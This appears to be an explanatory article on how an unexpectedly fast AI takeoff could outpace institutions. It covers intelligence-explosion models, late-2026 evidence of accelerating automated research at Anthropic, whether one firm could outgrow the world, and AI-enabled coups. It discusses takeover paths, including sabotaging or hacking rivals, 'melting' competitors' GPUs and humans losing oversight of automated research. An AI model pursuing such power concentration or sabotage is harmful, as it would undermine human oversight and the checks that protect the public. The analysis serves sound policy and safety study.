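# Political and Institutional Consequences of an Unexpectedly Fast AI Takeoff

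## What a sudden jump in AI capability would be, and what institutions assume

An artificial intelligence (AI) *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and ends with superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. A slow takeoff would last years or decades, and a fast one months or less.

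The usual explanation of how a takeoff could be fast is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI doing AI research accelerates AI progress, compressing years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who speculated about it in 1966. Takeoff is the move from one level of AI capability to a much higher one, and an intelligence explosion is one thing that could make that move fast. An explosion could begin before AGI, since a company might automate its own AI research while AI still did most other jobs badly.

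A sudden jump in AI capability would matter politically because it could happen faster than institutions can respond. Elections come every few years, and passing a law or building a factory can take as long. If AI capability rose in months by as much as people had expected over decades, ownership, control of the state, wages and the balance of power between countries could all shift before a country could hold an election, pass a law or build a factory. Researchers disagree about whether such a jump will happen.

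### What "faster than expected" is measured against

AI could surprise people by arriving early or by improving quickly once it arrives. Suppose AGI came in 2030 and superintelligence only in 2050. Many forecasters would have the date of AGI wrong, but legislatures would have twenty years to respond before superintelligence. If AGI instead came in 2050 and superintelligence followed within six months, the forecasters would have done better on the date, but legislatures would have at most six months to respond. The speed of progress after AGI arrives therefore matters more to institutions than the arrival date, though an early date also leaves them less time to prepare.

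The largest regular survey on when AGI will arrive puts it decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on forecasting questions, polled in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. These dates are for a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

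The same panel has a poor record on nearer questions. The institute asked it to forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel's underestimate of progress on software tasks is a reason to be less confident in its later dates, though it does not show that the panel is wrong about 2050.

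People who extrapolate from AI research itself give much earlier dates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, tentatively extrapolates that AI will complete research projects of several months' length by mid-2028. In a comment included in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's internal figures and gets AI leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successors.) These forecasts cover one kind of work, so they do not contradict the panel's 2050 date outright, but they would if automated research quickly led to the automation of all other work.

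*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that no group's forecasts were especially reliable. The forecasts therefore don't provide a firm schedule, but a fast takeoff would still contradict a looser expectation, common to most of them and to nearly all public planning, that large changes will take years.

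### How automated research could feed on itself

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods that turn a given stock of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI) into capable systems. A company can use a software improvement almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because someone has to build and equip a factory first.

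In this loop, AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments, and choosing what to try next. Because they are software, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies find improvements that lead to systems that need less computing power, are better at research, or both. The company then uses those systems for research, so its effective workforce grows without new chips or employees.

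That workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is roughly a word or less). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would provide 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

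Older technologies have feedback loops too. Better chips run better chip-design tools, but this hasn't led to runaway progress in chips. Human engineers still do much of the design work, so the loop speeds up only part of the process. AI could be different, because if it did all of AI research, each improvement would speed up the whole process.

Several frictions slow this feedback loop, and the best studied is diminishing returns. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because people make the easy discoveries first. Extra researchers also get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. Whether the loop can overcome diminishing returns depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is below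 1, each round of improvement yields less than the last and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady. If r is above 1, fully automated research speeds up for as long as r stays above 1.

A simple model shows why r matters. Let S be software efficiency and R the total research effort so far. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to R^r. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to S, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Together, these relationships imply that the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1−1/r).

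Take r = 1.5, so that the exponent is one third, and let efficiency start out rising sixfold a year. For the pace to reach ten times today's, S^(1/3) must reach 10, and so S must rise a thousandfold. The time this takes is 3 × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 6, which is about 1.5 years. At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Other values of r give quite different pictures:

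| r | Rise in efficiency needed for a tenfold pace | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,000,000-fold | about 3 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | about 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | about 1.1 years |

The range in the table comes from a study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues base their own calculation on that study and get a similar result. They average its parameters, find that each doubling of efficiency should take 76% as long as the one before, set the first doubling at 4.5 months (a little over sixfold a year), and reach a tenfold pace after about 17 months. One of the averaged parameters implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. But this makes little difference to the result. If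 progress is strictly proportional to the number of researchers and r is still about 1.4, the simple model gives 1.8 years.

Whether r is above 1 at all matters much more. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with a loop that dies out. With r at 0.7, the pace in the simple model would halve in about 1.3 years. The estimates also come from years in which compute was growing very fast, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most such estimates leave out gains made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Eventually r must fall below 1, since computation has physical limits. Nobody knows whether efficiency can improve a thousandfold before then, let alone a millionfold.

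The model also leaves out every friction except diminishing returns, and the most serious omission is compute. Researchers find and test software improvements by running experiments on chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a software-driven explosion is impossible, judging from the limited evidence available, however many automated researchers there are. If small experiments can stand in for large ones, as they already do to some extent, compute is less of a constraint. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Training data could also run short, though less so in coding and mathematics, where a system can check its own attempts and learn from the results.

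Tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit how much it can speed up research. If a tenth of the work still moved at human speed and everything else depended on it, infinitely fast AI on the other nine tenths would make research only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research because humans must still do the remaining tasks. A lasting explosion needs capability to keep rising too, a distinction that is lost when a single variable, S, represents software quality.

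Some steps in AI development are slow, such as frontier training runs, which can take three months or more. In the worked example, a year's progress would have to fit into well under half the length of one run. Developers might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or by finding ways to train faster. There is no direct evidence of how much either would help.

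Chan and colleagues make the modest claim that the path to an explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence. They also judge that automation had not yet made research productive enough to set one off, though the newest systems were probably getting close.

### Where automated research stood in late 2026

By the companies' own figures, AI does a large part of the work under human direction. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and by November it put the share at 90%, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). Code is only one part of research, so a more telling figure is the share of research and development that Anthropic's model Claude "leads". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains that this means completing most of a task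 from a high-level prompt under human supervision. That share rose from zero in February to 26% in August. By then, over 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were working in the company at any one time, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI and Google also say AI is present in nearly all their technical work, but OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

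None of this settles whether progress has sped up. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and move no faster if that work was never the bottleneck. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Opus 5.5.

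Outside evidence followed in November, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which thezvi quotes at length, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no clear bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during its work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current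 acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had answered informal polls with little effort and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

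Even so, the company moved towards METR's view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. In its stock-market filing of 2 November, Anthropic said that it might soon reach the line. By its filing of 10 November, it was treating the line as crossed, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. A sceptic could object that a prospectus is also meant to attract investors.

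A doubling with people still in charge is far short of an intelligence explosion. The worked example begins only when AI does all the research, and no company claims to have reached that point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that today's AI cannot build its successor without humans but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, points out that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The frictions described above may make progress slower than that.

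### What present institutions take for granted

Chan and colleagues see three classes of risk in an explosion. First, capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of a virus and of its vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture the vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time. Second, as humans drop out of AI research, they could lose oversight of the systems it produces. Third, checks on power could erode, both between and within states. Chan and colleagues have real doubts about all of this. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, laboratory experiments and supply chains would still take time, and rivals might copy each advance quickly enough to keep power spread out.

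Checks on power rest on at least four assumptions that a sudden jump in AI capability could undermine. These assumptions have been so dependable until now that constitutions and treaties rarely spell them out.

Chan and colleagues write that existing checks "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Rival firms, courts, auditors and opposition parties all depend on this rough parity. A regulator may have fewer and worse-paid lawyers than the bank it oversees, but it can follow the bank's arguments and sometimes win. A company with the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers working for it would put that parity in doubt.

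Owners and rulers also need other people's work. An employer has nothing to sell if the staff walk out. A president who orders an illegal crackdown needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and clerks to run the payroll, and any of them may refuse. Much of the bargaining power of workers and citizens comes from this dependence, and it would remain even if many laws were repealed, but it might not if machines could do the same jobs.

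States assume that power shifts slowly enough for them to bargain over the change. A country whose economy grows two percentage points a year faster than its neighbour's takes decades to overtake it, and meanwhile the two can sign treaties, find allies or get used to the new balance. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first.

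Finally, institutions assume that lawmakers and courts will have time to notice a problem and respond. Noticing is hard because companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and current reporting rules either cover such use poorly or do not specify what companies must measure. Even the companies may not notice in time. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had previously failed to spot a large increase in the speed of its own research promptly, and that this could happen again, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Responding is also slow. In the worked example, a legislature that opened hearings on the day research became fully automated, and passed a law eighteen months later, would be regulating software a thousand times more efficient than the software discussed at the hearings.

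## The view that one firm could own more than all its rivals combined

The first company to automate AI research might pull so far ahead that it owned more than all its rivals combined. The consequences would depend on what it owned and who counts as a rival. The company could have more compute than all other AI developers, more capital than all other firms in the industry, or more physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and robots) than the rest of the world. A company with most of the compute would be a monopolist, and governments have broken up or regulated monopolists before. They have never dealt with a company that owned most of the world's physical capital, which would be a larger economy than the rest of the world combined.

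### How far today's leaders are from a majority

Compute is the measure on which a single firm looks closest to a majority. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips and data centres, estimates how much compute five of the top frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.62 million. OpenAI's share of the total was 28%, so it would have needed two and a half times as much compute to match the other four combined. OpenAI may not have had the most, since the estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million.

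These five companies also probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. The rest goes to smaller developers, systems that choose advertisements and videos, and other uses. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a company with an eighth of the world total would pass half in a little under five years. Epoch AI doubts that the pace can last, because once the top developers use most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year from about $1 trillion.

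OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, mostly from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, it owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Ownership is concentrated and becoming more so, but among companies that compete with one another. Some AI developers even rent compute to their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, now SpaceXAI, up to $15 billion a year for one entire data centre and part of another.

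A company could gain a majority much faster by improving its software than by buying chips. If the five developers kept the compute they had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's software became 2.5 times as efficient as everyone else's, OpenAI could do as much AI work as the other four combined. This would take a lead of about six months if efficiency rises sixfold a year, the starting pace in the worked example above, or less than three weeks at ten times that pace. These figures assume that all four rivals are equally far behind and learn nothing from the leader. But the example shows how a company could have a majority of the world's useful AI labour while owning a minority of the world's chips, or even none of them.

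No company has a majority of the industry's capital either. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Amazon's share is about 30% of the four companies' total, so it too would have to more than double its spending to match the other three combined. The ranking could soon change, because SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

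Share prices show a similar pattern. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic went public that month at a valuation of $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. But Alphabet, Google's parent, was still worth over $3 trillion three weeks earlier, after losing about $500 billion, or 13% of its market value, in a day. A share price is also only a guess about future profits, and a company can't use its market value to build anything unless it sells shares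 and buys machines with the money.

The largest technology firms are far from owning a majority of the world's physical capital, which totals roughly $400 trillion. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together have spent a little over $2 trillion on capital in their entire history. Even if nothing they bought had ever worn out, that would be half of one percent of the world total. Anthropic's share of world output is smaller still. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is less than a tenth of one percent of what the world produces.

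| Measure | Company with the most | Its share | Growth needed to match the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by five frontier developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI | 28% | 2.5-fold |
| All AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Google | about 25% | 3-fold |
| Capital spending of the four biggest cloud and internet companies, 2026 | Amazon | about 30% | 2.3-fold |
| World physical capital | a hypothetical firm with $1 trillion | 0.25% | 400-fold |

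### How a leader could outgrow everyone else peacefully

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The obvious way to get one is through weapons. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a leader could get one through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He considers countries first, then companies, and calls his conclusions tentative.

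When economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. The United States economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew 2% a year, it still would be in a century. AGI could change this by letting an economy turn its output into workers. Today a country can spend its income on more machines, but it can't quickly buy more people to run them. If AI and robots did people's work, more output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce still more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much, and if they are right, the rest of his argument fails.

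He models accelerating growth with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as big has twice the growth rate. In this example, two economies start at sizes 60 and 40, k is 1/6000, and t is in years.

| Year | Leader's output | Other's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Other's growth rate |
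|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 2% | 1% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 100% | 2% |

For fifty years the two economies barely diverge, and the gap looks like an ordinary difference in growth rates. Most of the divergence comes in the last decade before year 100, when the equation gives the leader infinite output. That is impossible, so growth has to hit some limit before then, and the argument works only if that limit is high enough. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years at some point for one country to leave the others behind, and he finds it plausible that technology could eventually allow doublings in weeks.

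The equation treats each economy as if it grew alone, but countries trade, and if they trade freely, the bigger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone else had the same AI and traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25% to a little over 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

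A country with more than half of world output would still not be self-sufficient. No country makes advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Forethought's essay treats this as a setback the leader could overcome. If trade stopped suddenly and output fell by two thirds everywhere, the leader would keep its share and could go on to outgrow the rest. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover within two years, a delay that might seem small compared with permanent dominance. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. The argument is weakest in assuming that every country would lose the same proportion of its output. If the leader depended on foreign suppliers more than they depended on it, it could lose its majority when trade stopped.

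Another objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could forbid part of its economy from breaking away. A company is in much the same position, since its divisions can't leave and take their factories with them.

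Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to everyone else, much more seriously. Rivals can copy what the leader had to invent. American AI companies would also want to sell their systems to German manufacturers, because Germany has the factories and skilled workers that make AI valuable, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the United States would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try, by extending today's controls on chip exports.

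A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the remaining energy, or more if moving first brings an advantage, and keep that share after everyone else had caught up technologically.

### From a monopoly on AI to a majority of factories

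A company could outgrow the world in the same way. It would find it easier than a country to withhold its technology, because it would only have to decide not to sell, while a country has to stop its firms from selling to foreigners. But a company would start from a far smaller base. Davidson breaks its path into two steps.

The firm would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else and get a burst of software progress. Such a lead would normally be temporary, so the firm would have to entrench it, for example by buying up most of the world's AI compute. Better software would help, because a firm that gets more useful work out of each chip can afford to pay more for it. Impressive demonstrations would also attract investors. Other methods include lobbying for rules that favour the leader and sabotaging rivals through cyberattacks. The firm would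 then have to keep its monopoly for months or years while fighting antitrust cases and making the government reliant on its services.

Buying up the compute would be hard at today's prices. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so half of it would cost about $500 billion. Anthropic's share sale in November, the largest ever, raised $107 billion including a private placement. No company could raise five times as much every year unless investors had already concluded that it would win.

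With a monopoly, the company would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, weighted by quality. It would still need factories, robots and machines to act on what its AI worked out, and other people own almost all of those. It couldn't buy them directly, since even at $1 trillion a year it would need four centuries to reach $400 trillion. Davidson's answer is physical capital that reproduces itself, such as robots that build more robots and the factories to make them.

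Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital. Reaching $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, because 2 to the power of 8.6 is about 400. If the stock doubles every month, the company passes the rest of the world in under nine months. If it doubles every year, that takes over eight years, by which time a rival would almost certainly have comparable AI. Starting with $10 trillion saves only 3.3 doublings, or about three months if capital doubles monthly. A company with a six-month lead that starts from $1 trillion needs its capital to double about every three weeks. These figures assume that the rest of the world's capital does not grow, so they understate how long the company would need.

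Even the $1 trillion starting figure is high. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together would take about sixteen months to spend that much at their 2026 rate, and most of what they buy is chips and buildings, which can't make copies of themselves.

In the essay, Davidson doubts that physical capital would double every month and estimates that it would double about once a year just after AGI. He concludes that a company outgrowing the world is plausible but unlikely. In a note added later, he raises the odds but gives no number. He had been considering the technology available at AGI, but a company that had just been through an intelligence explosion would have much better AI and might design much faster-growing factories. How fast physical capital can double is an empirical question about mines, machine tools and power plants, and we can't settle it with the arithmetic above.

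Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, defended a stronger position in the comments on the essay. He thought that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff and nobody attacked or blockaded it, and that a company could too. The company would sell products such as drugs, video games and software, and spend the income on raw materials and human labour to build its first self-reproducing factories. It would keep its best AI and sell only the second best. Once its robot economy was bigger than everyone else's combined, it would hardly need the money.

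Davidson replied that existing companies would demand a large share of the gains. ASML has a monopoly on its most advanced machines, and the AI company would go faster with its help. ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months, and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the AI company could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff, or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since much of the important knowledge is stored on offline machines or in people's heads, and he thought building a substitute through the suppliers would take many months. He conceded that ASML would lose most of its bargaining power if the leader could stop everyone else from building superintelligence for years, perhaps by sabotage.

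By the end, Kokotajlo and Davidson mostly agreed on the logic. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could invent and build radically new production technology within three months at more than 5% but less than 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was over 5%. They differed mainly on how long the leading company would be without rivals and how fast it could build. The company's lead would have to last until its factories had multiplied enough, so even a ten-year monopoly would be too short if that took twenty years. Rivals that caught up in eight weeks would prevent this even if the factories doubled every month.

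### Altman's three endgames

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar outcome to his staff in the week of 13 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). The public knows of the talk only through anonymous accounts from people familiar with it, which the news outlet The Information first reported on 19 October.

Altman described three ways the race to superintelligence might end. In one, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency audits the most powerful systems before release and monitors how much compute everyone uses. Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI had publicly proposed such a body in May 2023, and Altman seemed to prefer this option. In another, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading developers merge or work under a single organisation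 that supplies models to its member countries, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN.

Altman called the remaining endgame the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, one developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He reportedly mentioned it for completeness, and said that OpenAI would decide within a year which path to support.

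Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência* points out that the melting need not be literal. The winner could buy the chips that rivals need, persuade suppliers to cut them off, or disable their data centres. The method matters because outbidding a rival is ordinary business while sabotage is a crime, though either would complete the first of Davidson's steps.

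The talk is weak evidence that any of this will happen, since Altman gave no probability and had a reason to cover every possibility. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. If the heads of several companies believe that one winner might take everything, each has a reason to go faster, even if they think that outcome would be terrible.

### Which checks on such a firm might survive

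Competitors, lenders, shareholders, customers and tax collectors all constrain large companies today. A company on the path Davidson describes would escape these constraints at different times, and some of them might slow it significantly.

Investors have the most influence early on, because AI companies need enormous sums before they earn much. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but The Tech Portal reports that it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is thirteen years' revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for a smaller round at $1.25 trillion. Even the richest companies are spending more than they take in. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36 billion left over after capital spending in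 the third quarter of 2025, and were $45 billion short a year later. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth in core* describes how Alphabet had its record one-day fall when advertising growth slowed but the company kept its spending plans.

This dependence would end once the company could pay for its own growth. Lenders would still have their contracts, but the company could repay its loans, and threatening to withhold the next one would no longer work. Shareholders might lose their influence even sooner. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public investors can sell their shares but can't outvote the people in charge. In a jump that takes months, investors might lose their chance to stop the company before they had seen a quarterly report.

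If one AI developer had a monopoly, cheap AI labour would let it enter almost any other industry. Suppliers might hold out longer than competitors, because ASML, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the owners of mines and power plants all have things that an AI company can't quickly make for itself. Their bargaining power depends on being able to wait for another buyer, so it lasts only while a rival developer is close behind. They would also have to want to resist, and TSMC, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD all bought Anthropic shares in the November placement, so they would profit if Anthropic won. Alphabet, which rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, bought shares too.

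Customers can restrain a company only as long as it needs their money. In Kokotajlo's account, the company needs a lot of money at first to pay for materials and labour, and a boycott at that stage would hurt it. But customers would have to give up the best AI while their own competitors kept using it, and few would do so alone. Once robots were mining the ore and building more robots, lost sales would hardly slow the company.

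Taxation could be the longest-lasting check on such a company, because factories have a physical location. Davidson pointed out to Kokotajlo that if a company built its robots in Germany, the German government could tax them even if all the shareholders were American. Fairly ordinary taxes could slow the company enough to matter. If its physical capital doubled every month before tax and it paid a fifth of everything it added in tax, each doubling would take five weeks or so, and reaching $400 trillion would take nearly eleven months instead of under nine. At a tax rate of one half, it would take over seventeen months. At either rate, a company with a nine-month lead would lose that lead before reaching $400 trillion.

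Existing corporate taxes might not prevent one firm from owning more than all its rivals combined. They fall mainly on profits, and many countries let firms deduct the cost of new equipment immediately, so a company that reinvested everything could grow for years and owe very little. A tax on the capital itself would work better, but a government would have to pass it in time, value machines that have never been sold, and collect from a company with far better accountants and lawyers than the tax authority has. The company could also threaten to build elsewhere, and governments would compete for its factories.

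Governments can enforce taxes because they physically control territory. A government doesn't have to outbid a company to send police to the company's data centres, and in the early stages a few officers would be enough to turn off the power. This holds as long as the police, and the officials who give them orders, answer to the government and not to the people who run the company's AI.

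## The view that a small group could use AI to take control of a government

Anyone who wants to seize a state has to win over many soldiers, police and officials, or at least persuade them to stand aside. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a small group would use AI in place of those people to seize state power illegitimately. The group might be a company's executives, some generals, or a president and a few aides.

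### Why coups need so many people

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which everyone has an incentive to do what others are doing, as Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. He rejects two common explanations of why some coups succeed: that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and that the side more popular among officers wins, as in an election. Officers in Ghana told him that they backed the side they expected to win and that their politics had little to do with it, as Danny Orbach recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

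Suppose ten commanders each control a tenth of an army, and a coup succeeds if at least six of them join. Even if their opinions of the government stay the same, the outcome can depend on what they expect each other to do. If each expects the others to join, joining is safe and all ten do it, but none will join if they expect the others to stay loyal, since that would be suicidal.

Coup plotters try to convince officers that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Generals are better at this than captains because they have more influence over what other officers hear, and their coups succeed more often. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's supporters spread word that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them and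 called off their attack on parliament.

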